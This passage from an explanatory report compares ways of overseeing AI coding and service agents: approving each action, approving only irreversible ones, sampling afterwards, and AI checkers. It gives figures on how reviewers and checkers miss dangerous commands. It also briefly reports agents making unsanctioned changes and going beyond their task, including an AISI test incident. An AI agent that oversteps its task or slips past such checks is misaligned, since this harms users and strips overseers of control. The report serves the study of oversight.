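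Many users stop answering approval requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and some interruptions had little to do with oversight, such as the 17% in which the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

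A high approval rate, like an override rate, can't show by itself whether reviewers are careful, since most requests are probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests they pay more attention to larger questions. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the approval rate for requests.

To test whether people notice danger, a research vendor commissioned by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request per person with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, although testers who got through that many may have been less careful from the start.

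An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a typical tester to the checker would have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

These results are strong evidence that people overlook dangerous commands in a long series of routine ones. But they probably understate how carefully developers protect their own work, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing to lose. Another limitation is that Anthropic sells the product the test favoured.

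### Asking only about consequential actions

One response is to ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same principle for its coding agent, Codex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also recommended that people review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

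Reviewing only irreversible actions could save a lot of time. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, reviewers could check 80 of the 10,000 daily actions in under three hours. However, a Claude model classified the actions, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where people can often undo a change. A benefits office whose agents send notices to applicants would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

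Fewer requests might also keep reviewers alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with real users, found that once people had written their own rules about when an agent had to ask, they saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond their task, but approved more of those they did see. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out under these rules.

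In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped an agent's unsanctioned change during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The incident supports keeping people at important decision points, but it doesn't show how often reviewers stop such changes.

The approach also depends on recognising which actions are consequential. In the invoice example, copying rows into a file is easy to undo, so it would probably go through without review. A reviewer would be asked to approve sending the file, but would need to know about the copying to see the problem. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who rarely have to intervene lose the skills and awareness of context they need when they do. They recommend measures such as rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but their position paper does not test these measures on agents.

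### Checking a sample afterwards

A company can also review some of its agents' work after they finish it. This causes no delay, and the reviewer can look at a whole task instead of a single step. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* already did most of their oversight this way.

The company should then sample whole tasks rather than individual actions. Suppose the 10,000 actions belong to 500 tasks of 20 actions each, and one task contains two steps that are harmful only in combination. Reviewing a random 5% of individual actions gives the company a 0.25% chance of seeing both steps. Reviewing a random 5% of tasks takes the same amount of work but raises that chance to 5%.

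Sampling gives an estimate of how often agents go wrong, which approval rates can't provide, but the estimate may be rough. If reviewers checked 500 random actions and found nothing harmful, the day's actions could still include almost 60 harmful ones, at 95% confidence. That assumes reviewers notice every fault. If they noticed only 39%, the catch rate for hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, there could be about 150 harmful actions. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with.

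Checking a sample of an agent's actions afterward can't recall a message or undo a missed rent payment. Sampling is therefore most useful for reversible actions and for finding faults that a company can correct before they affect more people.

### Letting another AI check first

AI developers increasingly use a second AI to check an agent's actions. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues for this on the grounds that agents will soon write more code than people can thoroughly review. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a reviewing agent for Codex that approves or denies actions that would cross a set boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). That August, Anthropic made its own checker the default for many Claude Code users.

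An AI reviewer doesn't tire, and its designers can control what it sees. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

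At those rates, about 17 of the 20 harmful actions among the 10,000 taken each day would be blocked and three would be missed, while 40 harmless ones would be blocked by mistake. A person could check all 57 blocked actions in under two hours, but the three missed ones would take effect without anyone seeing them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A person could settle such a question immediately, but only if the system asked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

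### Whether a human reviewed the decision

Each response changes what the company can truthfully tell a customer or an auditor. The table uses the figures above and assumes a person spends two minutes on each action.

| Arrangement | Review hours a day | Actions that take effect before anyone sees them | Accurate description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 333 | None | A person approved each step |
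| A person approves irreversible actions (0.8%) | 2.7 | 9,920 | A person approved the steps that nobody could undo |
| People check 5% afterwards | 16.7 | All 10,000 | People inspect a sample of the work |
| An AI checks every action and a person sees those it blocks | 1.9 | 9,943 | An AI checked each step, and a person checked the ones it stopped |

Real products may check fewer actions than the last row suggests. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's AI reviewer does not examine routine actions already allowed inside the agent's restricted workspace. A log entry marked "approved" therefore has to show whether a person, an AI or a standing rule approved the action.

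Under the ICO's draft guidance, neither sampling nor AI review would count as meaningful human involvement in decisions about individuals. Approving each step might not count either, if the reviewer never considers the application as a whole.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its test of the 1,053 testers supports the argument. A benefits office could accept this argument and still have a person review every decision. If its agents' 10,000 daily actions covered 500 applications, reviewers could spend six minutes on each complete file, including the original letter, just before the notice went out. That would take 50 hours, or a little over six shifts, instead of the 42 shifts needed to approve every action.
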